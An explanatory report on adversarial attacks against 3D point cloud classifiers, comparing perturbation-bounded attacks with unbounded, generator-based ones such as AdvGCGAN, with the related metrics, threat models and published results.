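# Adversarial attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers without perturbation bounds

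## Point clouds, their classifiers and attacks with a perturbation bound

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in 3D space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Self-driving vehicles and robots use point clouds produced by LiDAR scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses, and by depth cameras. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud as input and outputs the name of an object, such as "chair" or "bottle".

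An adversarial attack gives a classifier an input that it misclassifies but a person would still label correctly. Most attacks on point cloud classifiers are bounded, meaning that they start from a real cloud and move, add or delete points within some limit. An unbounded attack has no such limit. Its output only has to keep its true label, the class a human judge would give it. Whether the limit is worth keeping depends on how the classifiers turn points into a label and how one measures the distance between two clouds.

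### How a network classifies a set of points

A computer stores a cloud of n points as a table with n rows, each containing one point's x, y and z coordinates. The order of the rows has no meaning, so n! tables can represent the same cloud, and a classifier should return the same label for all of them. Images don't have this problem because each pixel has a fixed place in a grid. Early 3D networks used a similar grid, dividing space into small cells, or voxels, and marking the cells that the object filled. This takes a lot of memory and loses fine detail.

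Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, fed the raw coordinates to the network instead. A small network h, with the same weights for every point, turns each point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, called features. PointNet then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, which leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers for the whole cloud. A final network γ converts this list into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label:

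f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max { h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) } )

A maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, so shuffling the rows does not change it. On a standard test of 40 object classes, sorting the points and feeding them to an ordinary network gave an accuracy of 45.0%, averaging the features gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%. Adding two small networks that bring the points and their features into a standard alignment raised the 87.1% to 89.2%.

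Because PointNet keeps only the maximum of each feature, a point influences the label only if it supplies the largest value of at least one feature. Qi and colleagues call these critical points, and in their visualisations they roughly trace the object's skeleton. Deleting any other point leaves the output unchanged. This makes PointNet robust to random point loss, and accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points when half of the points were missing at random. It is less robust to deliberate changes, because an attacker can target the critical points or add a new point where it raises one of the maxima.

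PointNet processes each point separately until it takes the maximum over all points, so it captures the overall shape but misses how neighbouring points form an edge or a curve. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by applying PointNet to small neighbourhoods. It picks a set of centre points, each as far as possible from the earlier ones. It then gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, measures their coordinates from that centre, and runs a small PointNet on each group. The output is a smaller set of points with richer features, and the network repeats the procedure until one list of features describes the whole object. Real scans are dense in some places and sparse in others, so PointNet++ also combines neighbourhoods of several sizes and drops random points during training. With these changes, cutting the test clouds from 1,024 points to 256 lowered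 accuracy by less than 1%.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, introduced DGCNN, a network in which each point's neighbourhood changes from layer to layer. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes features for every link from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour. The point's new features are the maximum over these links. The next layer searches for nearest neighbours again but compares features instead of positions, so points on two distant legs of a table can become neighbours. In a 2019 comparison by Wang and colleagues, with 1,024 points per object, PointNet reached 89.2% accuracy, PointNet++ 90.7% and DGCNN 92.9%. This report covers the three networks mainly because attack papers use them as targets.

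### ModelNet40 and ShapeNet

The 40-class test comes from ModelNet, a dataset introduced in *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014). It contains 151,128 computer-aided design (CAD) models found online, in 660 categories. Crowd workers judged from thumbnails whether each label fitted, and the researchers then checked each model by hand, so the true labels of the untouched objects rest on human judgement.

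ModelNet40 is the subset that most classification papers use. It has 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Following the PointNet paper, researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each model and rescale the cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. A distance of 0.05 in an attack paper is therefore 5% of the sphere's radius.

ShapeNet (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) is larger than ModelNet40, with about three million models indexed and 220,000 of them sorted into 3,135 categories. ShapeNetCore, the part with the cleanest annotation, has about 51,300 models in 55 categories, and people verified the category and orientation of each. The categories are very uneven in size, with thousands of tables and chairs but only 56 caps, and the collection is weighted heavily towards rigid man-made objects. Both data sets also consist of complete digital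 models, while a scanner usually records only the surfaces that face it, so results on them may not hold for scanned objects.

### Networks that generate shapes

A bounded attack starts from a real point cloud and alters it. Attackers who want more freedom can instead use a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. *A Survey on Deep Geometry Learning* (2020) describes autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as the two most successful types; diffusion models became common for 3D shapes later.

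A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a shape, and the discriminator estimates whether a given shape is real or generated. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, and the generator gets better at producing shapes that the discriminator classifies as real, until the generated shapes come close to the real ones. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so the user can request a specific kind of shape, such as a chair. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks on classifiers.

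A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real shapes in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to undo those steps. To produce a new shape, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The shape emerges gradually, so the user can steer it during the process, for example by supplying part of an object as a condition or by slightly changing an intermediate result.

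An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a shape into a short vector called a latent code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the shape from that code. Training adjusts both to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Comparing the two is harder for point clouds because their points have no fixed order, and Wang and colleagues point out that one must first establish which input point corresponds to which output point. Similar shapes tend to have similar codes, so changing a code slightly often produces a plausible variant of the object.

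### Access, transfer and success

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network err. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which makes it harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do.

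The difficulty of an attack depends largely on what the attacker knows about the target classifier, the model they want to mislead. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters, so they can calculate how a small shift of each point would change the scores. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. They often work on a surrogate classifier, a model they can inspect, and hope that the resulting inputs also mislead the target. When attack inputs mislead a classifier they were not made for, this is called transfer. A no-box attack uses no classifier at all, not even a surrogate.

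The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attack inputs that the target classifier labels wrongly. For a targeted attack, only the chosen wrong label counts. The rate needs a baseline because classifiers also mislabel unmodified inputs. PointNet, with an accuracy of 89.2%, mislabels about one unmodified test cloud in nine, so an untargeted success rate of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

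### Moving and adding points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) describe *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, as the first extensive study of attacks on networks that take 3D data directly. They attacked PointNet with white-box access. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes of ModelNet40 and tried to make PointNet classify each object as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts.

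All their attacks solve the same kind of optimisation problem. Given a real cloud x, the attacker looks for an altered cloud x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

The term f(x′) measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score, and it drops to zero once the target class leads. D measures the distance between the two clouds. The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the changes to the cloud become obvious, and if it is too large, the attack fails. The point-shifting attack searches for a good λ in ten rounds and keeps the successful cloud with the smallest distance. This keeps the distance low but sets no limit on it in advance, though later work usually still counts the method as a bounded attack.

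The simplest version shifts existing points. Every point in the altered cloud then has a known counterpart in the original, and D can be a norm of the displacements. Xiang and colleagues used the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. Many other attacks use the L-infinity norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. A limit of 0.05 on this norm lets every coordinate of every point change by up to 0.05. The shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues succeeded in all 2,250 attempts with small changes. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by no more than 0.03.

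A norm of displacements is no use once the attacker adds points, since the new ones have no counterparts. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how far the altered cloud strays from the original. For each point of the altered cloud, one finds the nearest original point and squares the distance between them. The Chamfer distance is the average of these squared distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of them. With S for the original cloud and S′ for the altered one:

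Chamfer(S, S′) = average over y in S′ of [ min over x in S of ‖x − y‖² ]

Hausdorff(S, S′) = maximum over y in S′ of [ min over x in S of ‖x − y‖² ]

Other authors use the same names for slightly different quantities. Naderi and Bajić define the Chamfer distance as a sum in both directions, from the altered cloud to the original and back, and some papers leave out the squaring. Comparing values from two papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

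To add points, the attack places copies of existing points at critical positions, optimises their positions, and discards those that hardly move. Every attempt succeeded again, with an average of 88 added points under the Hausdorff distance and 51 under the Chamfer distance. The farthest added point lay 0.18 from the object under Hausdorff and 0.42 under Chamfer, which averages distances and so allows a few distant points if the rest stay close. Such distant points are easy to see, and outlier filters delete them.

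Xiang and colleagues then limited the attacker to adding a few compact shapes near the object. To find promising places, they collected the critical points of objects in the target class and looked for spots where these points were concentrated. Adding one small cluster of points at such a spot succeeded in 78.8% of attempts, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. Miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each, meant to mimic small drones hovering around the object, succeeded in 54.6% of attempts with one and 97.3% with three. They left open how anyone would place loose points around a physical object.

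They call all the methods that add points "adversarial point generation", which can be misleading, because each of these attacks keeps every point of a real object and only adds extra ones. A from-scratch attack, by contrast, starts with only random noise and a class label.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the adversarial clouds on classifiers other than the one whose parameters the attacker knew. For these tests, they counted any wrong label as a success.

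| Classifier | Shifted points | Added points (Hausdorff) | Added points (Chamfer) | Three clusters | Three aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, attacked directly (wanted label only) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| PointNet, different initial weights | 5.5% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 48.3% | 39.2% |
| PointNet, augmented training data | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| DGCNN | 1.9% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
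| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

The drop is steep even though the test had become easier. PointNet++ mislabels 9.3% of untouched clouds across all forty classes, so its row may contain little more than ordinary mistakes, although the ten classes in this experiment may not be typical. Nearly all the attacks that shift or scatter points failed against a PointNet retrained from different initial weights. Clusters and aeroplanes worked more often, possibly because they were placed where the wanted class tends to have its critical points, and those places may be similar from one PointNet to the next.

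The untargeted white-box attack in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) may add at most n points, none farther than a distance ε from the object, with both limits fixed in advance. With 25 points and ε = 0.05, the attack misled PointNet in 36.5% of cases and DGCNN in 12.6%. With 100 points and ε = 0.1, the rates on the same objects were 99.5% and 60.0%. The success rate of a bounded attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bound. On ScanObjectNN, a collection of real indoor objects, the attack misled PointNet in 59.0% of cases under the tighter limits.

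### When distance and shape come apart

Researchers limit the distance so that the altered object still looks like the original. We can see how well this works on a toy cloud of four points, the corners of a unit square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

Suppose an attacker moves the corner at (1, 1) outward by 0.2, to (1.2, 1). The other three points stay in place, and the moved point's squared distance to its nearest original point is 0.2² = 0.04. The Chamfer distance is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.01, and the Hausdorff distance is 0.04. The right side of the outline now leans, so the shape is no longer a square.

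Now suppose the attacker replaces the four corners with the midpoints of the four edges: (0.5, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). Each midpoint lies 0.5 from the nearest corner, or 0.25 after squaring, so the average and the maximum are both 0.25. The Chamfer distance is 25 times as large as before and the Hausdorff distance about six times as large, even though every new point still lies on the outline of the same square.

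Four points are too few to show a shape, and someone who saw only the midpoints might join them into a smaller, tilted square. But the effect also occurs in dense clouds. Arya and colleagues report that in their clouds of 1,024 points, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is around 0.05, as large as the lower of their two ceilings. If the points lie at random on the surface, the points in a second sample of the same chair will be about that far, on average, from the nearest points in the first. The Hausdorff distance they use (unsquared, and taken in both directions) is the largest of these gaps, so resampling the chair would almost certainly exceed the 0.05 ceiling even though the chair itself is unchanged.

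The norms can assign an even larger distance to a change that leaves the point cloud the same. For example, swapping two rows in the table of the square's corners gives an L-infinity distance of 1, although no point has moved.

One-directional distances can also be zero even when the shape has clearly changed. If the attacker deletes a corner of the square, leaving a triangle, the three remaining points all coincide with original points, so both distances are zero. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by forbidding the attacker to remove points. A two-directional measure would detect the deletion, because the missing corner is one unit from the nearest remaining point.

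The bound is still useful. If no point is missing and each has moved only a tiny amount, the object almost certainly keeps its true label, so an experiment can use thousands of clouds without a human judge checking each one. But clouds outside the bound can keep their label too. A fresh sample of the same chair, or a different chair of the same kind, lies outside a tight bound and is still recognizable as a chair, yet a bounded attack cannot use it. Point distance does not always reflect how much the shape has changed, which is the main argument for dropping the bound.

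## What changes when the bound is removed

Song, Kushman and colleagues dropped the perturbation bound for images in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). In their example, an attacker who wants to mislead a self-driving car can put stickers on an existing stop sign or manufacture a new one. The new sign may be smaller or use a different font, as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign. It has no original from which to measure a distance. They argue that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat, however far it lies from known examples.

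### Two sets of inputs

Song and colleagues define both kinds of attack as sets. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives an input x, and o(x) the label a human judge, the oracle, would give it. The oracle labels only inputs in O, the set of all inputs that look like real examples to a person. T is a set of test inputs with known labels, and ε is the bound.

Bounded = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

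Unbounded = { x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

A bounded adversarial example x starts from a test input x′ that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker changes x′ by at most ε, so that its true label stays the same but the classifier's label changes. The change can be measured with a norm or, for point clouds, a Chamfer or Hausdorff distance. The unbounded definition requires only that the classifier and the judge disagree about an input in O, so every bounded example is also an unbounded one. Random noise that a classifier labels "chair" still doesn't qualify, because a person would see no object in it and it is therefore not in O.

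*Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts these definitions for AdvGCGAN, which generates objects from random noise. The paper's unbounded set is the same as the one above, but its bounded set seems to contain a misprint, since it requires f(x) = f(x′) = o(x′) together with o(x) ≠ f(x). The classifier would then give the altered cloud the same label as the original even though the true label had changed, as when a chair is turned into a table and the classifier still outputs "chair". Bounded attacks do the reverse. The version by Song and colleagues fits those attacks, so it is the better one to use here.

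### Searching a generator for mistakes

To find members of the unbounded set, an attacker needs a source of new inputs that people will recognise, because there is no real input to alter. Song and colleagues used a conditional GAN for images, written g(z, y), where z is a vector of random numbers and y is a class. They trained it on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

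The attack starts from a random vector z⁰ and a class y, such as the digit 3. It then adjusts z to minimise

−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f(t | …) is the target classifier's confidence in a wrong label t, and raising it lowers the sum. The λ₁ term penalises entries of z that move more than a small margin r from their starting values. Without this penalty, searches from different starting points might all end at the same image. The λ₂ term rewards images that c, an auxiliary classifier trained together with the GAN, still assigns to class y. During the search, c stands in for the human judge. Song and colleagues hypothesise that c's errors are largely unrelated to the target's.

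The attack softly limits changes to the random vector z but not to the image, which can change a great deal when z changes a little. Song and colleagues explain the errors much as others had explained those caused by small pixel changes. If the classifier's score depends roughly linearly on z, tiny shifts in its m entries, each in the direction that pushes the classifier toward an error, add up to a change in the score that grows with m.

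Song and colleagues first attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences. Such a defence proves for a given image that no change of up to a certain size per pixel can alter the label. For changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the proofs showed that bounded attacks could succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one classifier and 5.8% against the other. Their generated images succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. They point out that this does not invalidate the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images.

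Adversarial training, which adds attack inputs to the training data, was no better a defense. On MNIST, Song and colleagues attacked a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The best published bounded attack had succeeded against it in 10.4% of cases, and the generated digits succeeded in 85.2%. For a face classifier with similar training, the rates were 20.5% and 91.1%. The two rates in each pair are not strictly comparable, because the bounded attacks could produce any wrong label, while the generated images had to produce a particular one, which is harder.

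A bounded attacker could also raise the bound. Song and colleagues tried this against the certified classifiers, increasing ε until a standard bounded attack succeeded about as often as their own attack, which generates digits. They then showed people pairs of images, one adversarial and one real, and asked which was which. People picked out the heavily perturbed digits 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other. The generated digits were harder to spot, at 76.8% and 78.2%, but people still did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

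### Ordinary errors count too

The unbounded definition does not require an attacker, so an untouched test cloud counts as an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it. PointNet mislabels about 267 clouds in the ModelNet40 test set. A classifier has no unbounded adversarial examples only if it agrees with people on every recognisable input, so finding one shows only that the classifier is imperfect.

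Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits a random, unmodified real input and hopes for an error. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since none had a perfect test score. Many of the defences against small perturbations raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack more likely to succeed.

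The bounded definition excludes most of these cases by requiring the classifier to classify x′ correctly. Published evaluations do not always apply that condition. The standard measure that Gilmer and colleagues describe counts any wrong label after the perturbation, even if the classifier was already wrong before it. Evaluations of bounded attacks can therefore have the same problem, but with a generator there is no original whose label one could check first.

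### Someone has to judge the label

Without a bound, people have to check the true label of each attack input. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball, the region within ε of a known input, as a way of propagating labels, since every input in the ball gets the label of its centre. Inputs outside the balls don't get a label this way. For example, an attacker may ask a generator for a 3 and get something that looks more like an 8. If the classifier then outputs "8", it is right and the attack has failed.

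Song and colleagues paid crowd workers for this check. Five workers labelled each image or rejected it as unrecognisable, and the majority decided. On untouched MNIST digits, the majority matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time. To test certified defences, Song and colleagues collected 1,000 images for each requested digit, all of which the target classifier had labelled as a different digit. The success rate would have been 100% if misclassification were the only criterion. The reported rates of 86.6% and 88.8% count only the images that workers agreed showed the requested digit. For the digit 1, workers agreed in only 48.3% of cases against one classifier and 57.3% against the other.

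They chose digits and the sex of a face partly because these are easy to judge, and they avoided datasets with more ambiguous labels. Point clouds may be harder to judge. Naderi and Bajić note that people are less familiar with them than with images, so changes may be less obvious. For example, a judge may find it harder to tell a desk from a table in 1,024 dots on a screen than in a photograph.

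Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which people judge whether each attack is valid. They kept the task as simple as possible, asking only whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and parameters and may submit any picture, whether a photograph, a rendering or the output of a generative model. A picture counts only if at least three people look at it and all of them are certain that it shows one of the two and not the other. The object must also be real and completely visible, and it must fill at least half of the image.

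To break the defence, an attacker needs only one picture x that passes this test (x is in O) and that the defence answers wrongly (f(x) ≠ o(x)) rather than abstaining. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require a correct answer on at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Because people had to check every picture, each team could submit only ten a day.

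Brown and colleagues also calculated what share of all possible images a bounded evaluation covers. They allowed each pixel of 40,152 test images to change by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels and reported a share of less than one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their formula gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither figure is much use for assessing attacks, because nearly all possible images are noise that no judge could label. The share of recognisable images covered would be more relevant, but nobody knows how to count those images.

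The contest apparently never got past its warm-up, in which defenders faced three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and one that rotated and shifted the picture. The scoreboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows that an ordinary network classified only 1.6% and 4.0% of pictures correctly under the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on everything, and the organisers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. That notice is still there, and a directory entry for the repository, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020.

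A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the picture and rounding the output to 0 or 1 stopped both pixel attacks without making the classifier any better at recognising birds. The contest therefore produced no measurement of how well a classifier that may abstain resists unrestricted attacks.

### Who can supply a whole input

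Dropping the perturbation bound makes sense only if real attackers aren't limited by one. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they are allowed to submit, and look for a realistic example of each.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
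| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that contains the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone with face recognition |

Most research on bounded attacks comes closest to the class in which the attacker's changes must be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues found many cases where subtlety would help the attacker, but none where it was essential. An attack that may generate any shape, as long as it is a chair, is content-constrained. If the chair must also look like one from a real dataset, the input has to be non-suspicious as well.

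Uploading a file gives the attacker the most freedom. Suppose a website for 3D-printing designs uses a point cloud classifier to block weapon parts. The uploader creates the whole file, which doesn't have to resemble any earlier version. It does have to print as a working part, which is a stricter condition than looking like one and closer to the malware author's requirement that the program still work. The uploader may not control every point, however. If the website samples its own points from an uploaded surface, the attack has to work for whichever points the website draws.

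The uploader probably does not know the classifier's parameters and may get only a few attempts. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after the first prohibited upload, and the same could apply here. People who download the file are unlikely to report it if they want the part, although a moderator might see it. A different uploader, who wants to share a particular copyrighted design, can only alter that design, so a generator of new objects is useless to them. A large, visible change to the original may do no harm.

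An attacker targeting a car's classifier usually controls objects on or near the road, which the car's sensor turns into points. The attacker can build a complete object but cannot choose the coordinates the sensor records. An attacker who could replace the point cloud inside the car's computer would have little reason to make it look like anything, because nobody looks at the cloud while the car is driving. Keeping the object recognisable to people matters when it stands in the street, where other drivers and the police can see it.

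Such an attacker also has simpler options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A specially shaped object would be worth the trouble only if it had some advantage over crude sabotage, such as lasting longer before someone removes it. The attacker would also need to know a lot about the car's software, or have a surrogate classifier whose errors transfer to that software.

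Whether an attack on a face scanner has to look natural depends on whether people are watching. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it, including an object that no person would take for a face, so requiring the input to look natural underestimates the attacker. At a guarded entrance, the disguise has to convince people as well. Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker there would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which might fool both the guard and the scanner, to glasses designed only to fool the scanner. In both cases the attacker has to make a physical object. Some phones also compare the depth measurement with an ordinary picture and a heat map, so a misleading 3D shape might not be enough.

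It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the attacker settles on a generator before the defender trains the classifier, the generator defines a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can then train on samples from it and do better against that generator. An attack that never consults a classifier is vulnerable to this kind of training. An attack that searches for errors in the current classifier can be rerun after each update, but the attacker needs access to the updated classifier or a good surrogate.

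### Security or generalisation

One objection to the wide definition is that it merges security with ordinary generalisation. Even if nobody ever attacked a chair classifier, machine learning researchers would ask whether it copes with unfamiliar chairs. Song and colleagues partly accept the connection. They attribute both bounded and unbounded examples to covariate shift, where a classifier's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data.

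Dai and colleagues first trained AdvGCGAN's generator only to produce realistic shapes, without targeting any classifier, and its clouds already misled PointNet++ about 99.9% of the time. They suspect that the generated clouds differ from real ones in local details, on which PointNet++ relies heavily. The result may show only that PointNet++ cannot handle this generator's output, and such a high rate leaves almost no room to measure what an attack adds.

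Defenders of the wide definition reply that real attackers do not keep to a perturbation bound. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, say that attackers are often not limited to small modifications. Email spammers have long composed images from scratch to get past filters. Users of a phone app that detects hot dogs fooled it with staged photographs and ordinary objects, apparently without knowing anything about the network. A company whose product fails this way gains little from learning that the inputs exceeded an agreed bound.

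Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence designed for bounded perturbations works outside its bound. They attacked the defence by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its bound of 0.3 per pixel, by changing only the background of each digit and leaving the pixels in and around the strokes unchanged. The digits remained readable, and the defence failed on all of them. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, repeating this until the classifier was wrong. Six or fewer attempts were enough half of the time, without any access to the network's parameters. Attacks outside the bound can therefore be quite easy, even without a generative model.

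This is a good reason to study unbounded attacks, but not every error is a security problem. Ordinary accuracy depends on how often errors occur in normal use. In a dissenting note in the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that security also depends on whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and use them against other models. The images that a simple one-step attack can produce occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images, yet most of them fool an undefended classifier.

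By this standard, an evaluation would also need to show more than a high error rate on generated shapes. It would need to show how much the search adds to the errors the generator causes anyway, and whether the shapes also fool a classifier the attacker cannot inspect. Song and colleagues tested such transfer with digits generated to fool the Madry network, keeping only those whose labels people had confirmed. The same architecture without adversarial training still labelled 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of real digits. The stronger of the two certified classifiers labelled 84.3% correctly, compared with 98.2% of real digits. Its accuracy fell furthest, to 63.0%, when the attack also added an ordinary bounded perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel to the generated digits.

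## AdvGCGAN: generating adversarial objects from random noise

The first attacks on point cloud classifiers to use a generative model still started from a real object. *LG-GAN* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains a network that takes a clean cloud of N points and a chosen wrong label, and outputs a deformed cloud of N points. An encoder computes features at four resolutions, from all N points down to N/8. The network attaches the chosen label to these features, and a decoder turns the result into new coordinates. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: a loss that is low when the target classifier outputs the chosen label, the L2 distance from the clean cloud, and a loss from a discriminator that compares the outputs with clean clouds.

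Once trained, LG-GAN takes about 0.04 seconds per object, compared with about 41 seconds for the point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues. On ModelNet40, PointNet gave the chosen label in 98.3% of cases, but PointNet++ did so in only 11.6% and DGCNN in 14.5%. LG-GAN also deforms objects much more, with an L2 distance of 0.35 compared with 0.01 for the slower attack. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their point clouds were no longer centred on the origin. Recentring the clouds reduced the success rate from 98.2% to 82.6%, so part of the attack's effect came from displacing the whole object.

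AdvPC, by Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, uses an autoencoder and sets a fixed limit on how far each coordinate may move. It shifts the points of a clean cloud to produce a cloud x′ that minimises

(1 − γ) · m(x′) + γ · m(G(x′))

Here m measures how far the classifier is from making an error, G is the autoencoder and γ is 0.25. The second term rewards clouds that still mislead the classifier after the autoencoder rebuilds them. The autoencoder has learned what real shapes look like and removes many perturbations that work on only one network, so those that remain should transfer better. With a limit of 0.18, clouds made for PointNet misled DGCNN in 22.4% of cases, compared with 6.8% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues under the same limit. *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models* (Dai and Xiao, 2024) later tested AdvPC on ShapeNet chairs and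 found a transfer rate of 0.9%. Transfer rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same attack.

AdvGCGAN, short for Adversarial Graph-Convolutional Generative Adversarial Network, is a from-scratch attack. Its generator produces an attack cloud from a random vector and a class label, without a clean cloud, although training the generator still requires thousands of real shapes and white-box access to the target classifier. In their image attack, Song and colleagues left their GAN unchanged and searched for a suitable random vector for each image. Dai and colleagues instead train the generator until most random vectors lead to a misclassified cloud, so no search is needed afterward.

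### From a random vector to 2,048 points

The generator comes from tree-GAN, which Shu, Park and Kwon described in *3D Point Cloud Generative Adversarial Network Based on Tree Structured Graph Convolutions*. It builds a point cloud as a tree whose root is a vector of 96 random numbers. In each of seven layers, every node produces a fixed number of children: 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 64. This gives 32 nodes after six layers and 32 × 64 = 2,048 points after the seventh.

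Each layer also updates the nodes with a graph convolution, an operation that combines a node's own values with those of related nodes:

new pᵢ = σ( F(pᵢ) + sum over ancestors qⱼ of Uⱼqⱼ + b )

F is a small network, the matrices Uⱼ and the constant b are learned, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. DGCNN uses a point's nearest neighbours instead of its ancestors. A generator would have to search for these neighbours again in every layer as the shape forms, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of points. Tree-GAN needs no search because a point's ancestors are the nodes on its path back to the root. Points with many common ancestors tend to end up close together. Shu and colleagues found that the same branches formed the tail, or the cockpit, of different aeroplanes.

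Dai and colleagues turn this into a conditional GAN by adding the class label to the generator's input. Their discriminator outputs a score D for how real a cloud looks, and an auxiliary classifier within it, f_ac, estimates the probability of each class. A GAN with a built-in classifier like this is called an AC-GAN. As in the attack by Song and colleagues, the auxiliary classifier stands in for the human judge. For a requested class y, the generator should produce a cloud x that f_ac labels y and the target classifier f labels as something else.

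### The four terms of the loss

The generator learns by minimising

L = L_dis + λ₁ L_obj + λ₂ L_out + λ₃ L_UL

where the three λs are weights.

**L_dis, the discriminative loss,** covers realism and the requested class. For a generated cloud x, its main parts are

−D(x) − log f_ac(y | x)

The first part falls as the discriminator scores the cloud as more realistic, and the second falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the requested class. Dai and colleagues also add a gradient penalty to this loss, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between real and generated clouds. Shu and colleagues put this penalty in the discriminator's loss instead, where one would expect it.

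**L_obj, the objective loss,** is the attack. It can be written as

L_obj = − sum of log f(y′ | x), over generated clouds x with f(x) = y

In a targeted attack, y′ is the chosen wrong label. In an untargeted attack, it is whichever wrong label currently has the highest probability. (The published formula puts a minus sign in front of a cross-entropy loss, which taken literally would make the wrong label less likely. The version above follows the paper's description.)

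The sum includes only clouds that the target classifier still labels correctly. Suppose PointNet gives a generated chair a probability of 0.7 for "chair" and 0.2 for "sofa". The cloud adds −log 0.2 = 1.61 to L_obj, and training adjusts the generator to raise the probability of "sofa". If the probabilities shift to 0.40 for "chair" and 0.45 for "sofa", the attack has succeeded and the cloud adds nothing. Without this rule, training would keep pushing the probability of the wrong label towards 1, which Dai and colleagues avoided because it could damage the shapes.

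For targeted attacks, the rule as written can drop a cloud from the sum too early. If the attacker wants "sofa" and PointNet outputs "table", the rule drops the cloud because its label is no longer correct, even though the attack has not succeeded.

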